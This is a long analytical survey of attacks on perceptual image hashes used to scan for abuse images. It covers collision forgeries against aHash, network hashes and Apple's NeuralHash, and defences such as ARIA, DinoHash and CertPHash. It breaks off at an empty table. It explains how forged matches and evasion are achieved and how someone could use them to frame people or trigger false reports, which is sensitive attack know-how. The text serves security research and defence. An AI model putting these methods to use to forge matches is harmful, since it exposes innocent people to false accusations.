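In 2020 Brian Dolhansky and Cristian Canton Ferrer of Facebook AI attacked nine hashes in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*. Three of them, aHash, dHash and pHash, had no learned parts. aHash works like Ofcom's example but with a finer grid, dHash records whether brightness rises or falls from each cell to the next, and pHash compares the strengths of the picture's broad wave patterns. The other six took their embeddings from AlexNet, three sizes of ResNet and two of EfficientNet, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer compressed each embedding to fewer numbers and wrote a 1 for each number at or above its median.

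In the white-box tests, the attacker had the whole hash function, including the resizing step, so the forgeries could be full-size images. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of photographs from different ImageNet categories and 1,000 from the same category. They altered one picture in each pair to make its hash equal the other's, and counted only a match in every bit as a success. A real service would often accept a near match, but an attacker who can match a hash exactly doesn't need to know the service's threshold.

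The results for the 256-bit versions were as follows.

| Hash | Exact collisions | Average squared change | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 100% | 0.032 | 0.76 |
| dHash | 97.0% | 0.022 | – |
| pHash | 97.3% | 0.030 | – |
| AlexNet | 94.1% | 0.004 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 95.7% | 0.001 | 0.62 |
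| EfficientNet-B5 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.63 |

A shorter 2021 workshop version of *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* gives 98.1 per cent for pHash. Chance cannot explain these rates, because accidental exact matches occurred for about 2 in 1,000 pictures with this version of aHash and for fewer than 1 in 1,000 with the others. Pairs from the same category were slightly easier to collide and needed smaller changes.

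The network-based hashes matched lightly altered photographs to their originals 77 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for the simple hashes, but they were not noticeably harder to forge.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer call the changes "minuscule", which understates them. If the third column gives the mean squared change per value on a scale of 0 to 1, as seems likely, the typical change was about 8 grey levels for the ResNets and EfficientNets, 16 for AlexNet and 38 to 46 for the simple hashes. The rough formula from the last section predicts the aHash figure well. The 256 bits of aHash come from a 16 by 16 grid of cells, and moving half the cells to the other side of the average takes a change of about 0.25 × √(128/256) ≈ 0.18, or 45 grey levels.

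The last column gives the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small regions in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Forgeries against the networks scored lower than those against aHash, even though their pixels had changed far less. This is probably because fine noise disrupts local patterns, while changes to broad areas of light and dark leave them intact. Scores between 0.6 and 0.8 suggest damage that a careful viewer would notice. The researchers had set their search to favour reaching the collision over preserving the picture, so a more patient forger might have preserved it better.

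They also tried to make pairs of pictures match at earlier stages of the computation, since a match at any stage guarantees the same hash. They chose 12 stages for each network-based hash. When they targeted the early stages, the altered picture tended to turn into the target picture, which defeats the forger's purpose. From about the seventh stage on, the altered picture kept its own appearance and still reached the exact hash. This partly supports defenders who hope that pictures with matching hashes will look alike. Even in an undefended network, the early layers retain enough detail that pictures that match there must look alike, but the embedding retains too little detail to ensure this.

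### Attackers who know only part of the function

A weaker, "grey-box" attacker might know that a hash uses a publicly available ResNet but not how the embedding becomes bits. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer tested this setting by trying forgeries made for one hash on others. For this test, they relaxed the definition of success to count any pair whose distance fell below a threshold at which 99 per cent of nearest neighbours were true copies.

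Forgeries transferred well between hashes built on the same family of networks, and best when the network was identical and only the final step differed. Knowing how the function shrinks the picture was enough to attack the three simple hashes. Forgeries made for a simple hash very rarely fooled a network-based one, and vice versa. Forgeries also succeeded less often across different families of networks, even though all the networks had been trained on the same photographs.

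When a company builds a private hash on a public network, an attacker who guesses the network has most of what they need for a forgery, even if the company never reveals the hash's last step. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* therefore advises operators to withhold even general details, such as the base model and the training data.

### NeuralHash in August 2021

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer attacked network-based hashes that they had assembled themselves. In August 2021, outsiders carried out the same kind of attack on a function that was already on Apple's devices.

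Apple announced its scanning plan at the beginning of August. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, and within hours someone else had made two different images with the same hash. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes this account from the technology site Motherboard. A news report quoted by OSnews gives the publication date of the reconstruction as 17 August. Ygvar had recovered the network from iOS 14.3, which Apple released before it announced the plan. Educated Guesswork identifies the person who made the collision as Cory Cornelius.

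The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote the same day, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), that the next step was to produce innocuous pictures that NeuralHash would classify as prohibited. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* records that by early September a website was displaying several pictures of kittens, each altered to have the same hash as one particular picture of a dog. The altered kitten pictures were second preimages, and the dog picture stood in for an illegal image.

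Apple told Motherboard that Ygvar had found a generic version of NeuralHash, not the one it would use for scanning, and that other checks would catch forgeries. MacRumors reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, responded that Apple might change the function before launch, but he expected that if this version had collisions, the final one would too. Apple withdrew the plan, so nobody tested a final version. Green's expectation is still the more plausible, because the method used against NeuralHash did not depend on the particular weights Apple had chosen.

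The extraction also allowed outsiders to check how often innocent pictures collide by accident. Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, published his results on 19 August in *neuralhash collisions* (2021). He had hashed all 1,431,168 images in his copy of ImageNet and searched for identical hashes. He found 8,272 files that were identical copies and another 595 matches between different files. Nearly all of the 595 involved resized, recompressed or watermarked copies, which the function is meant to match. Two were real collisions, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm.

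NeuralHash produced 2 collisions among about 1.02 trillion pairs of ImageNet images, or about 2 in a trillion. Dwyer calculated a rate of 2 in 2 trillion, which counts every pair twice. If the bits were fair coin flips, the expected number of collisions would have been about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. NeuralHash therefore collided roughly as often as an ideal hash of about 39 bits would, though two collisions are too few for a precise estimate.

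Dwyer's rate is about 300 times lower than the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured on celebrity portraits, which fits their finding that the function works less well on faces. It also explains why their equally large set of pictures without people produced no collisions, because the expected number at Dwyer's rate was only about 0.04. Apple reported 3 false matches among 100 million photographs, which would imply the same rate if its database held about 15,000 hashes. Apple did not publish the database's size, and a larger database would imply a lower rate. Dwyer concluded that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected. He also noticed that both colliding pairs showed objects on plain backgrounds, which he thought unlike the pictures in an abuse database.

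Forged collisions in NeuralHash are much easier to obtain than accidental ones. Dwyer needed more than a million photographs to find two accidental pairs, and no one could have chosen either pair in advance. Forgers produced deliberate pairs within hours, and Dwyer wrote that the quality of forged images had improved significantly in the day since his previous post.

### Forging matches for 10,000 photographs

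The August collisions were single demonstrations, and the failure rate of an attack cannot be estimated from a handful of successes. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic measurement for NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, published at a peer-reviewed conference in 2022. They extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac and assumed an attacker with full access to the function, its gradients and at least some of the hashes in the reference database.

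The real database was secret and held hashes of illegal images, so the researchers built a stand-in from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then tried to turn 10,000 ImageNet photographs into false matches, after removing two that also appeared among the dogs. The target for each photograph was the dog hash nearest to its own. The search altered the photograph step by step to give the right signs to the 96 numbers that determine the hash bits, with a penalty for lowering its structural similarity to the original. It stopped as soon as all 96 bits matched, or after 10,000 steps if they did not.

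The search succeeded for 90.81 per cent of the photographs and took 1,190 steps on average. If NeuralHash had been an ideal hash, a blind search for any of the 20,580 targets would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ attempts.

The altered photographs had an average structural similarity of 0.965 to their originals, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Struppek and colleagues also report the Euclidean length of the change, which averaged 20.8 on NeuralHash's scale of −1 to 1. Across an image's 388,800 values, that is a typical change of about 4 grey levels out of 255. The most heavily altered value in each picture changed by about 40 levels on average. This is well above the common limit of 8 levels, but the search was not designed to keep the largest change small.

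These changes are also larger than simple theory suggests. *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, shows five forgeries with their hashes before and after the changes. Comparing the hashes shows that the originals differed from their targets in 18, 18, 18, 19 and 22 bits. The formula for independent weighted sums predicts that flipping 19 hash bits for a picture of this size takes a typical change of less than half a grey level. The measured average was nearly ten times that, probably because real gradients overlap and real photographs are smooth. The changes were still small enough that most of the forgeries looked much like ordinary photographs.

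Struppek and colleagues also tested evasion and concluded that NeuralHash did not withstand it, even when the attacker could not compute gradients. To measure how much a hash reveals about its picture, they gave a small network only the 96 bits. It named the right one of 1,000 ImageNet categories 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing, and its top ten guesses included the right category 17.8 per cent of the time. One hash therefore reveals little, but somebody with thousands of hashes from the same phone might learn what kinds of pictures its owner keeps.

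### Pictures generated to fit a hash

Struppek and colleagues also made forgeries without a starting photograph, using StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. They chose a hash, generated a picture, and used the gradients of StyleGAN2 and the hashing network to adjust the numbers until the picture had the chosen hash. They did this with versions of StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces, painted faces, dogs and microscope slides of breast tissue. The pictures looked entirely different from each other but had exactly the same hash.

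The researchers give no success rate for this method, and they say that the pictures contained artefacts and that anyone could easily recognise them as fakes. They leave open whether a generator could produce convincing pictures for a given hash. The pictures still add to the evidence from the altered photographs, because the researchers could choose any hash as the target instead of taking the nearest one. They are also a real case of matches that only excess invariance can explain. The artefacts are weak evidence about what a forger could do today, because image generators have improved so much since 2021.

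### How visible the changes are

Most of the altered photographs in the main experiment contained patches of colour, which Struppek and colleagues describe as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. This is their own judgement, and they did not ask other people to pick out the forgeries. The similarity scores support it, but a small, glaring patch can still leave the average score high.

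Struppek and colleagues' average similarity score of 0.965 is higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, but the two experiments differ too much to show that forgery became cleaner within a year. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer paired their pictures at random and had to match 256 bits. Struppek and colleagues matched 96 bits, most of which already agreed, and built the similarity score into their search, which raised it.

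How much visible changes matter depends on who sees the picture. A victim who receives a photograph with a faint coloured smear, with no original to compare, will probably blame compression. A reviewer who sees the picture after a match will see at once that it doesn't show abuse, however visible the changes are. The patches would matter most where software screens uploads for signs of tampering, but none of these experiments included such software.

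### Whether the targets were realistic

Choosing the nearest of 20,580 hashes as the target left the attacker considerably fewer bits to change. If the bits were fair coin flips, the nearest hash would differ from the photograph's own in about 28 bits, compared with 48 for a typical hash. The five printed examples differ in only 18 to 22 bits, probably because real hashes cluster. In four of the five, the original photograph's hash differed from the target in no more than 20 per cent of bits, so it would have matched before any alteration under the threshold used in *Double Down on Defense*. The five examples were selected, so they may not represent the whole sample.

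Whether an attacker gets this head start depends on the attacker's goal. Hintersdorf and colleagues worry that a government could use the system to identify supporters of a protest movement. The government would alter photographs that supporters are likely to share, making them match entries already in the database. It would then spread the photographs on social media and wait for the phones that save them to report a match. Because this attack adds nothing to the database, an auditor who inspected every entry would find nothing wrong. The experiment reproduced this situation, in which the photograph is fixed but any entry can be the target. To carry out the attack, the government must be able to read the database and see the matches.

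Somebody who wants to frame an acquaintance, or to flood the operator with false alarms, may instead know only one hash in the database but can start from any innocent picture. Struppek and colleagues did not test this, but the head start should be about the same because distance between hashes is symmetrical. A forger who hashes 20,000 holiday photographs and starts with the one nearest to the target has about as many bits to flip as one who has a single photograph and picks the nearest of 20,000 targets.

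An attack is hardest when both the picture and the target are fixed. None of these experiments measured a success rate against NeuralHash under that condition. The kitten images of September 2021 all matched a single dog image, but the attackers could choose the kittens. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer did fix both images by using random pairs, and their white-box search still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, though they attacked other networks and the damage to the images was more visible.

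A database of dog images is also a questionable substitute for a database of abuse images, which mostly show people. Nobody outside the organisations that hold the real hashes knows how those hashes are distributed. If they resemble the hashes of the celebrity portraits, whose bits are less balanced and more correlated, the hash of an innocent photograph of a person may start closer to a target hash than these experiments suggest.

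### Exact matches and differences between devices

Both research teams required every bit of the hashes to match. This understates the danger for a service that accepts any match within a set threshold. Apple's plan relied on exact matches, so the requirement was realistic there, but it raised a difficulty that the experiments did not address.

NeuralHash can give slightly different hashes for the same image on different machines. Ygvar warned that the reconstruction's hashes might differ from an iPhone's by a few bits, because the network has more than 200 layers and different chips round arithmetic differently. The developer Hector Martin, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, put the difference between an iPad and a recent Mac at 9 bits. Educated Guesswork observes that Apple would have had to make the results consistent or store every variant of each hash.

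Because of rounding errors, a forged picture that matches on the forger's computer might not match on the victim's phone. Hintersdorf and colleagues compared their rebuilt network with a separately extracted copy on 100,000 photographs, and the two disagreed on only one bit of one hash. But those were ordinary photographs, and most of their 96 numbers were well away from zero. The search for forgeries in these experiments stopped as soon as the last sign changed, so several of a forged picture's numbers may be only just past zero. That would make the picture unusually sensitive to rounding and to the recompression that messaging services apply to photographs. The 90.81 per cent counts forgeries that matched on the researchers' own machine, and neither team measured how many would still match after being sent to a phone. A forger could allow for this by continuing the search until every number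 was safely past zero, but the change to the picture would be more visible.

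## The argument that robust training can repair the hash

None of the networks attacked between 2020 and 2022 was trained to resist attacks. Facebook's test hashes used networks trained to classify photographs, and NeuralHash was trained to tolerate ordinary edits. Researchers who build robust hashes therefore blame the training and not the idea of a public perceptual hash. They argue that an ordinary network tells pictures apart partly by faint patterns people do not notice, so an attacker can change those patterns without visibly changing the picture. If training penalises this reliance, they say, the network has to use shapes and layouts, which nobody can alter unnoticed. Singhi and colleagues, who designed DinoHash, point out that NeuralHash had no such defence and claim that training against attacks makes both evasion and forgery "extremely difficult", even for someone who has the weights.

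### What ordinary training provides

Many newer embeddings come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled pictures, for instance by teaching it to give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings. This is close to what a hash has to do, so these embeddings might already be harder to attack than a classifier's. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised networks with one trained on labels. They froze each network, added a simple classifier on top, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet before and after a range of attacks.

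The labelled network fell from 76.1 to 34.5 per cent. MoCoV3, the best self-supervised network, fell from 74.6 to 40.5 per cent. DINO, the predecessor of the network in DinoHash, fell from 75.3 to 34.2 per cent. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are generally more robust, but three of the seven ended up below the labelled network. When they used the same embeddings to outline or locate objects, every network lost around three quarters of its score or more.

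These averages also overstate the networks' robustness, because they include attacks that apply the same change to every image. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tailored the change to each image and used a task closer to hashing, in which the embedding is used to judge which of two images is more like a third. DINO's accuracy fell from 90.2 per cent without an attack to 1.1 per cent with one, although the attack changed no colour value by more than 4 levels out of 255.

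DINOv2 may be more robust. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on several frozen networks, and the success rate of its best attack never exceeded 62 per cent on DINOv2. It attributes this to DINOv2's training, which combines objectives for the whole picture and for small patches. But a success rate of 62 per cent is still far too high for a hash that attackers can study for as long as they like. Using a larger network doesn't seem to help. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2, including the middle one that DinoHash uses, and got its best results from the smallest, whose lead over the other two grew under attack.

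Some evidence supports the claim that training matters. Çağatan and colleagues compared three generations of MoCo and found that attacks removed 71 per cent of the accuracy of the first, 52 per cent of the second and 46 per cent of the third. They attribute most of the improvement to extra layers added during training. Engineers did not design those layers to resist attack, and the gain is correspondingly small.

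### Searching for the worst change during training

Adversarial training makes resistance an explicit goal. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on a batch of pictures. Adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage within a fixed limit:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε

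θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, δ for the change to it, L for the loss, and ε for the largest change allowed in any colour value. The inner step searches for the most damaging δ while the weights stay fixed. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. The defender repeats both steps for every batch, and so runs the white-box attacker's search in advance on millions of pictures.

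For a single bit made from a weighted sum, the inner search can be solved exactly. The worst change moves every value by ε in the direction that pushes the sum towards zero, which shifts the sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. As an example, take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels made of 196 uniform blocks, whose brightness varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. One hash bit gives each of the 150,528 values its own random weight of +1 or −1, and another gives all the values in a block the same weight of +1 or −1. With ε at 8/255, an attacker can shift either sum by about 4,700. The sum typically lies about 97 from zero with the random weights and about 2,700 from zero with the block weights. Flipping the bit therefore takes a change to each value of about 0.16 of a grey level with random weights and 4.6 grey levels with block weights.

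The outer step can change the weights but not the pictures, and the loss falls when the weights shift from fine detail to broad areas. The attacker then needs a change nearly 30 times as large to flip this bit. That change is still within the limit of 8, so robust training makes the bit harder to flip but not impossible.

A network has no such formula, so the inner search takes a few steps along the gradient and keeps the worst change it finds. *ARIA* (Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that training with a single step was unstable because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step search but remains vulnerable to longer ones. Using two or three steps avoided this but made training 1.9 and 2.3 times slower, respectively.

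Adversarial training also requires access to the weights. *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that when an embedding network is frozen inside a larger vision-language model, engineers would have to retrain the whole model. A hash doesn't have this problem, because only a fixed matrix and a row of signs follow the network.

### Robust fingerprints for tracing photographs

ARIA was the first defence of this kind for image attribution, which means matching a picture found online to a trusted original. Andriushchenko and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker because C2PA, an industry standard for recording where pictures come from, recommended computing perceptual hashes on users' own devices to protect their privacy.

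They started from contrastive learning. Each batch contains two versions of every picture, and training pulls the embeddings of the two versions together while pushing those of different pictures apart. For picture i and its other version j, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(i, k)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the sum runs over every other picture k in the batch, including j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and the batch holds one unrelated picture. If the cosine is 0.9 with the matching version and 0.1 with the unrelated picture, the loss is 0.18. If an attacker makes both cosines 0.5, it rises to 0.69. The inner search can raise the loss by separating copies or by bringing strangers together, so the training resists small steps towards both evasion and forgery.

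Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network on a million images from an art portfolio website and tested it on photographs that people had manipulated, for instance by swapping a face. The network had to find each photograph's original among two million unrelated stock pictures. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and the researchers saved the attacked images as JPEG files before testing, so the changes had to survive compression.

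| Network | Originals found | Originals found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attribution network | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| New training data, no defence | 88.6% | 0.4% |
| ARIA | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| ARIA with an added term for binary hashes | 87.5% | 76.4% |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and third rows, but the second row shows that most of the gain on unattacked pictures came from better training data, while nearly all the gain under attack came from adversarial training. The 85.1 per cent is for an embedding of ordinary numbers, and the version trained to give binary hashes reached 76.4 per cent. The defence slightly lowered recall on pictures with everyday distortions and no manipulation, from 97.8 to 96.4 per cent.

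The protection weakens once changes exceed the training limit. In a smaller test with 500 unrelated pictures, the network trained against changes of 8 levels found 97.8 per cent of originals without an attack, 60.0 per cent when attackers could change values by 16 levels, and 15.4 per cent at 32.

All these figures concern evasion. ARIA's closest test to forgery used a different network, OSCAR-Net, which should refuse to match a manipulated photograph to its original. The attacker altered the manipulated photograph to force a match. Without robust training, OSCAR-Net made the right decision 81.1 per cent of the time normally and 22.9 per cent under attack. Robust training raised these figures to 85.9 and 66.3 per cent, but this time it also greatly reduced the share of ordinary copies that OSCAR-Net found, from 66.4 to 38.1 per cent. Forgery was unusually easy here, however, because the two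 photographs already looked much alike.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also removed the limit on changes. Starting from a plain grey image, they searched for pictures with the same binary hash as a chosen photograph, and found an exact match every time with both the ordinary and the robust network. The matches from the ordinary network were obscure fine patterns, while those from the robust network began to show the shapes of the objects in the target photograph. This extends the finding of Engstrom and colleagues on embeddings to binary hashes, where the attacker has to match only signs, and it is good evidence that a robust hash forces a forger to draw something like the target. But the search tried only to match the hash, whereas a forger would also try to keep the picture looking innocent. ARIA did not test whether a forger could do both against a robust hash.

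### How DinoHash's first training objective collapsed

DinoHash applies adversarial training to the 96-bit hash described earlier, which uses whitening to reduce DINOv2's 768 numbers to 96 and keeps the sign of each. Singhi and colleagues believe they were the first to train a perceptual hash against attack, although ARIA had already trained fingerprints this way and could also convert them into hashes.

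Their first objective expressed the goal directly. For each training picture x, the inner search looked for a nearby picture x′ whose hash differed from that of x in as many bits as possible, and the outer step reduced the difference:

min over H of Σ max ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖₁

H is the hash function, and the double bars count the differing bits. Training on this objective made the function give every picture the same hash. No attack can change such a hash, so the loss is zero, and nothing in the formula requires different pictures to have different hashes.

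Singhi and colleagues then replaced H(x) with the hash that the original function, as it was before any training against attack, gives to the same picture:

min over H of Σ max ‖H(x′) − H_orig(x)‖₁

The original function stays fixed, so the targets differ from picture to picture. If its output bits behave like fair coin flips, a constant hash now differs from the target in about 48 of the 96 bits on each picture, so collapse is no longer the best solution. To reach a low training loss, the network has to reproduce the original hash on the attacked picture.

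The version they trained has two further changes. Its loss compares the 96 numbers before their signs are taken, because small changes to a number usually leave its sign alone, so the sign gives no useful gradient. The comparison uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and desired probabilities. They also added a second term for unattacked pictures, which made training converge faster, and gave it a weight of 500. Taken at face value, this weight makes an error on an untouched picture count 500 times as much as the same error on an attacked one, which favours fidelity to the original hash over robustness. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 256 pictures each, about 5.1 million in total. All the pictures came from a collection of AI-generated images, and the attacks changed them by up to 8 levels.

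Anchoring may let operators replace a hash function already in use without rebuilding their reference database, provided the new function gives unattacked pictures nearly the same hashes as the old one. This matters where operators hold only hashes and cannot lawfully obtain the pictures to compute new ones.

DinoHash's training can make it harder to move from one hash to another by small steps, but anchoring preserves any collision the original function already had. If two different-looking pictures had the same hash before training, they have the same target during training, and DinoHash's loss has no term for the distance between pictures that could separate them. ARIA's contrastive loss does push such a pair apart when both pictures appear in one batch.

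### What 62 per cent means

Singhi and colleagues report that DinoHash scored 62.0 per cent when an attacker could change each value by 4 levels, and 64.8 per cent at 8 levels. NeuralHash scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent, and Stable Signature, a watermarking method from Meta, scored 0.0 per cent in both cases. They do not say what these percentages measure, so the comparison does not establish whether the defence works.

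The score of 62.0 per cent could be the share of bits that stay the same, since the paper uses that measure for ordinary edits. The attack would then have flipped about 36 of the 96 bits in the average picture. That is far above the paper's example threshold of 8 bits for its registry, and also above the 19 bits that a 20 per cent threshold would allow. On this reading, DinoHash resists the attack much better than NeuralHash, where practically every bit was reversed, but the average attacked picture still no longer matches.

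The score could instead be the share of pictures that still match after the attack. In that case, more than six pictures in ten still match with the defence, which is a real improvement, but a service would need to know what threshold was used. A remark elsewhere in the paper suggests that the threshold was generous. To explain why hashes are harder to attack than classifiers, Singhi and colleagues say that an attacker has to change at least 500 outputs of a 1,000-number hash but only one output of a classifier. An attacker evading a real service needs to flip only slightly more bits than the threshold allows, not half of them.

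It is also odd that the score rises when the attack gets stronger. Every change allowed at 4 levels is also allowed at 8, so the most damaging change at 8 levels must do at least as much damage as the most damaging one at 4. If both scores describe the same hash and the same pictures, the attack at 8 levels missed changes that the attack at 4 levels had found, and the true score at 8 levels is no higher than 62.0 per cent and may be well below it. Differences between samples could also explain the 2.8-point gap. In either case, the figures measure how well DinoHash resisted one particular search rather than the best possible one.

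The comparison does not score forged matches separately. To guard against them, Singhi and colleagues rely mainly on an encrypted registry that hides the stored hashes, but they have published the hash function itself. A workshop abstract, *DINOHash*, announces its release in standard formats that anyone can run and calls the method inherently more secure than watermarking.

### Proofs in place of attacks

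A gradient-based inner search may miss the worst change, both in training and in testing. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) replaces the search with a calculation that covers every change within the limit. The paper's attacker knows the network, its weights and the matching threshold, and can choose targets from the stored hashes.

The calculation, called bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input could take after an attack and works out the range each later number could reach. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one number per layer. The input lies between −1 and 2. Multiplying by 2 gives a range from −2 to 4. The next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 0 to 12, and multiplying by 4 gives 0 to 48. No input in the starting range can produce an output outside the final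 range, so if every value in the final range counts as a match, no attack within the limit can succeed.

In a real network, the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same input x, which lies between −1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two units separately gives a range from −3 to 3, and later layers multiply the error. More careful methods track how each number depends on the input, which narrows the ranges but takes longer. An ordinary network may therefore be impossible to certify even where no attack on it exists. CertPHash trains the network so that the calculated ranges stay narrow.

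The training starts from an existing hash. The network learns to reproduce the hashes that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives to the training pictures, including versions that have been rotated, cropped or compressed, so these hashes act as an anchor in the same way as DinoHash's original function. The total loss is

L = L_evasion + λ L_collision + μ L_func

where λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

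The anti-evasion term is an upper bound on how far any allowed change could move a picture's hash from the correct one. Reducing it therefore limits the worst case.

The anti-collision term takes two different pictures from the batch and calculates a lower bound on the distance between their hashes after an attack. If the bound is below the matching threshold, the term adds the shortfall to the loss; otherwise it adds nothing. When Yang and colleagues removed the term, the rate of false matches between ordinary pictures was high, and giving the term even a small weight brought the rate down.

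Early in training, while the limit on changes rises gradually from zero to its final value, the functionality term keeps the ranges stable by penalising layers whose ranges widen too much or in which a few units dominate. The term then fades out. It also has a large indirect effect on ordinary accuracy, as including it raised the share of cropped copies that the hash recognised by 20 per cent and that of mirrored copies by 50 per cent.

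The main experiments used everyday photographs from the COCO collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with PhotoDNA's hashes as the training target. Yang and colleagues compared CertPHash with two other versions of the same network, one trained without a defence and one with ordinary adversarial training.

| Training | Pictures certified against evasion at 8 levels | Evasion rate under attack | Collision rate under attack |
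|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial training | 0.01% | 68.8% | 21.7% |
| CertPHash | 100.00% | 1.0% | 18.7% |

The attacks in the last two columns could exceed the certified limit, so the 1.0 per cent does not contradict the proof. CertPHash is far better than adversarial training against evasion but only slightly better against forged matches between photographs, where most of the improvement comes from using any training against attacks. The successful forgeries changed the typical pixel value by about 25 grey levels, which would be plainly visible. CertPHash had a larger advantage against forged matches on handwritten digits, where the collision rate was 100 per cent without a defence, 57.0 per cent with adversarial training and 21.4 per cent with CertPHash.

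In another test, Yang and colleagues trained the hash on celebrity portraits and sexually explicit pictures, then altered portraits to match the nearest explicit picture. None of 6,000 portraits matched after changes of up to 8 levels, and only 0.04 per cent did at 16 levels, but 21.3 per cent did at 32. When the hash was trained against changes of only 1 level, 44.3 per cent matched at 32 levels. Yang and colleagues describe this hash as tolerating changes 32 times larger than those in training, which overstates its robustness because the attack succeeded almost half the time.

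### What the certificates cover

The proof against evasion also restricts forgers who make small changes. Suppose the matching threshold is T and an innocent photograph's hash is more than 2T from the target. If no allowed change can move that hash by more than T, the altered photograph's hash will still be more than T from the target and can't match it. Yang and colleagues certified photographs that they had kept out of training, so a forger who starts from one of those has to exceed 8 levels unless its hash was already within 2T of the target. No portrait matched at 8 levels, which is consistent with this.

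They also certify resistance to collisions separately. For each test picture, they calculate a region of the input space that contains every picture with a matching hash, then check whether the regions of different test pictures overlap. On handwritten digits, 95.4 per cent passed at PDQ's usual threshold, compared with none for either of the other training methods. The calculation was too demanding to run on the photographs, so this certificate covers only a four-layer network and digits of 28 by 28 pixels.

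This certificate is weaker than its name suggests. If two regions do not overlap, no single picture matches both test pictures, but a forger only needs to match the target and has no reason to preserve the starting picture's hash. Yang and colleagues also limited each region to pictures within 96 grey levels of the test picture at every value, because the bounds were otherwise too loose. A picture that looks nothing like the target will usually differ from it by more than that at some value, so the certificate does not cover many of the pictures that a forger drawing something new would try.

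The proof for 64 by 64 pixel images could also cover small changes to larger pictures. If a service shrank every upload to that size by averaging neighbouring pixels, changing the upload's pixels by at most 8 levels would change the thumbnail's pixels by at most 8 levels, so the proof would still apply. But shrinking discards detail, so any two large pictures with the same thumbnail would have the same hash, however well the network was trained.

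On ordinary edits, CertPHash did better than the hashes it imitated. Yang and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a true copy scores as more similar than an unrelated picture. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash scored 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84. This version was trained against changes of only 1 level, but on the portraits and explicit pictures, training for more robustness by raising the limit to 8 levels lowered the score only from 0.914 to 0.911.

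The comparison somewhat favours CertPHash, because its training included several of the edits in the test and the pictures were much smaller than the 360 by 360 pixels NeuralHash is designed for. A score of 0.98 also does not show that a hash is fit for use. The score averages over all possible thresholds, but a service that compares each upload with a million stored hashes needs a threshold at which false matches are extremely rare. At that threshold, a hash with a high average can still miss many copies.

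Training with the defence took only about six hours on a single graphics processor, roughly five times as long as training without it and slightly less than adversarial training. Computing a hash takes no more computation than with an undefended network of the same size. These results all come from the designers of the hash, but *Double Down on Defense* has since included DinoHash and the PhotoDNA and PDQ versions of CertPHash in its own tests.

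### Robust embeddings and human judgement

Robust training might stabilize a hash by making it insensitive to differences that people see, as happened with Tramèr and colleagues' digits. Croce and colleagues provide evidence that this is not inevitable for photographs. They trained DINO and also CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions, with the same kind of anchor as DinoHash. Each network had to give an attacked picture the embedding that its original version gave the untouched picture.

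They then compared the embeddings with human judgements in the NIGHTS collection, in which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others was more like it. An embedding matches a person's judgement if it places the chosen picture closer to the reference. Croce and colleagues also used the embeddings to sort pictures as safe or sexually explicit, giving each one the label of the most similar picture in a labelled set of 1,500. They measured how often an attack could make a safe picture count as explicit. The attacker could change pixel values by up to 4 levels in the similarity test and up to 8 in the sorting test.

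| Embedding | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack | Safe pictures judged explicit | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
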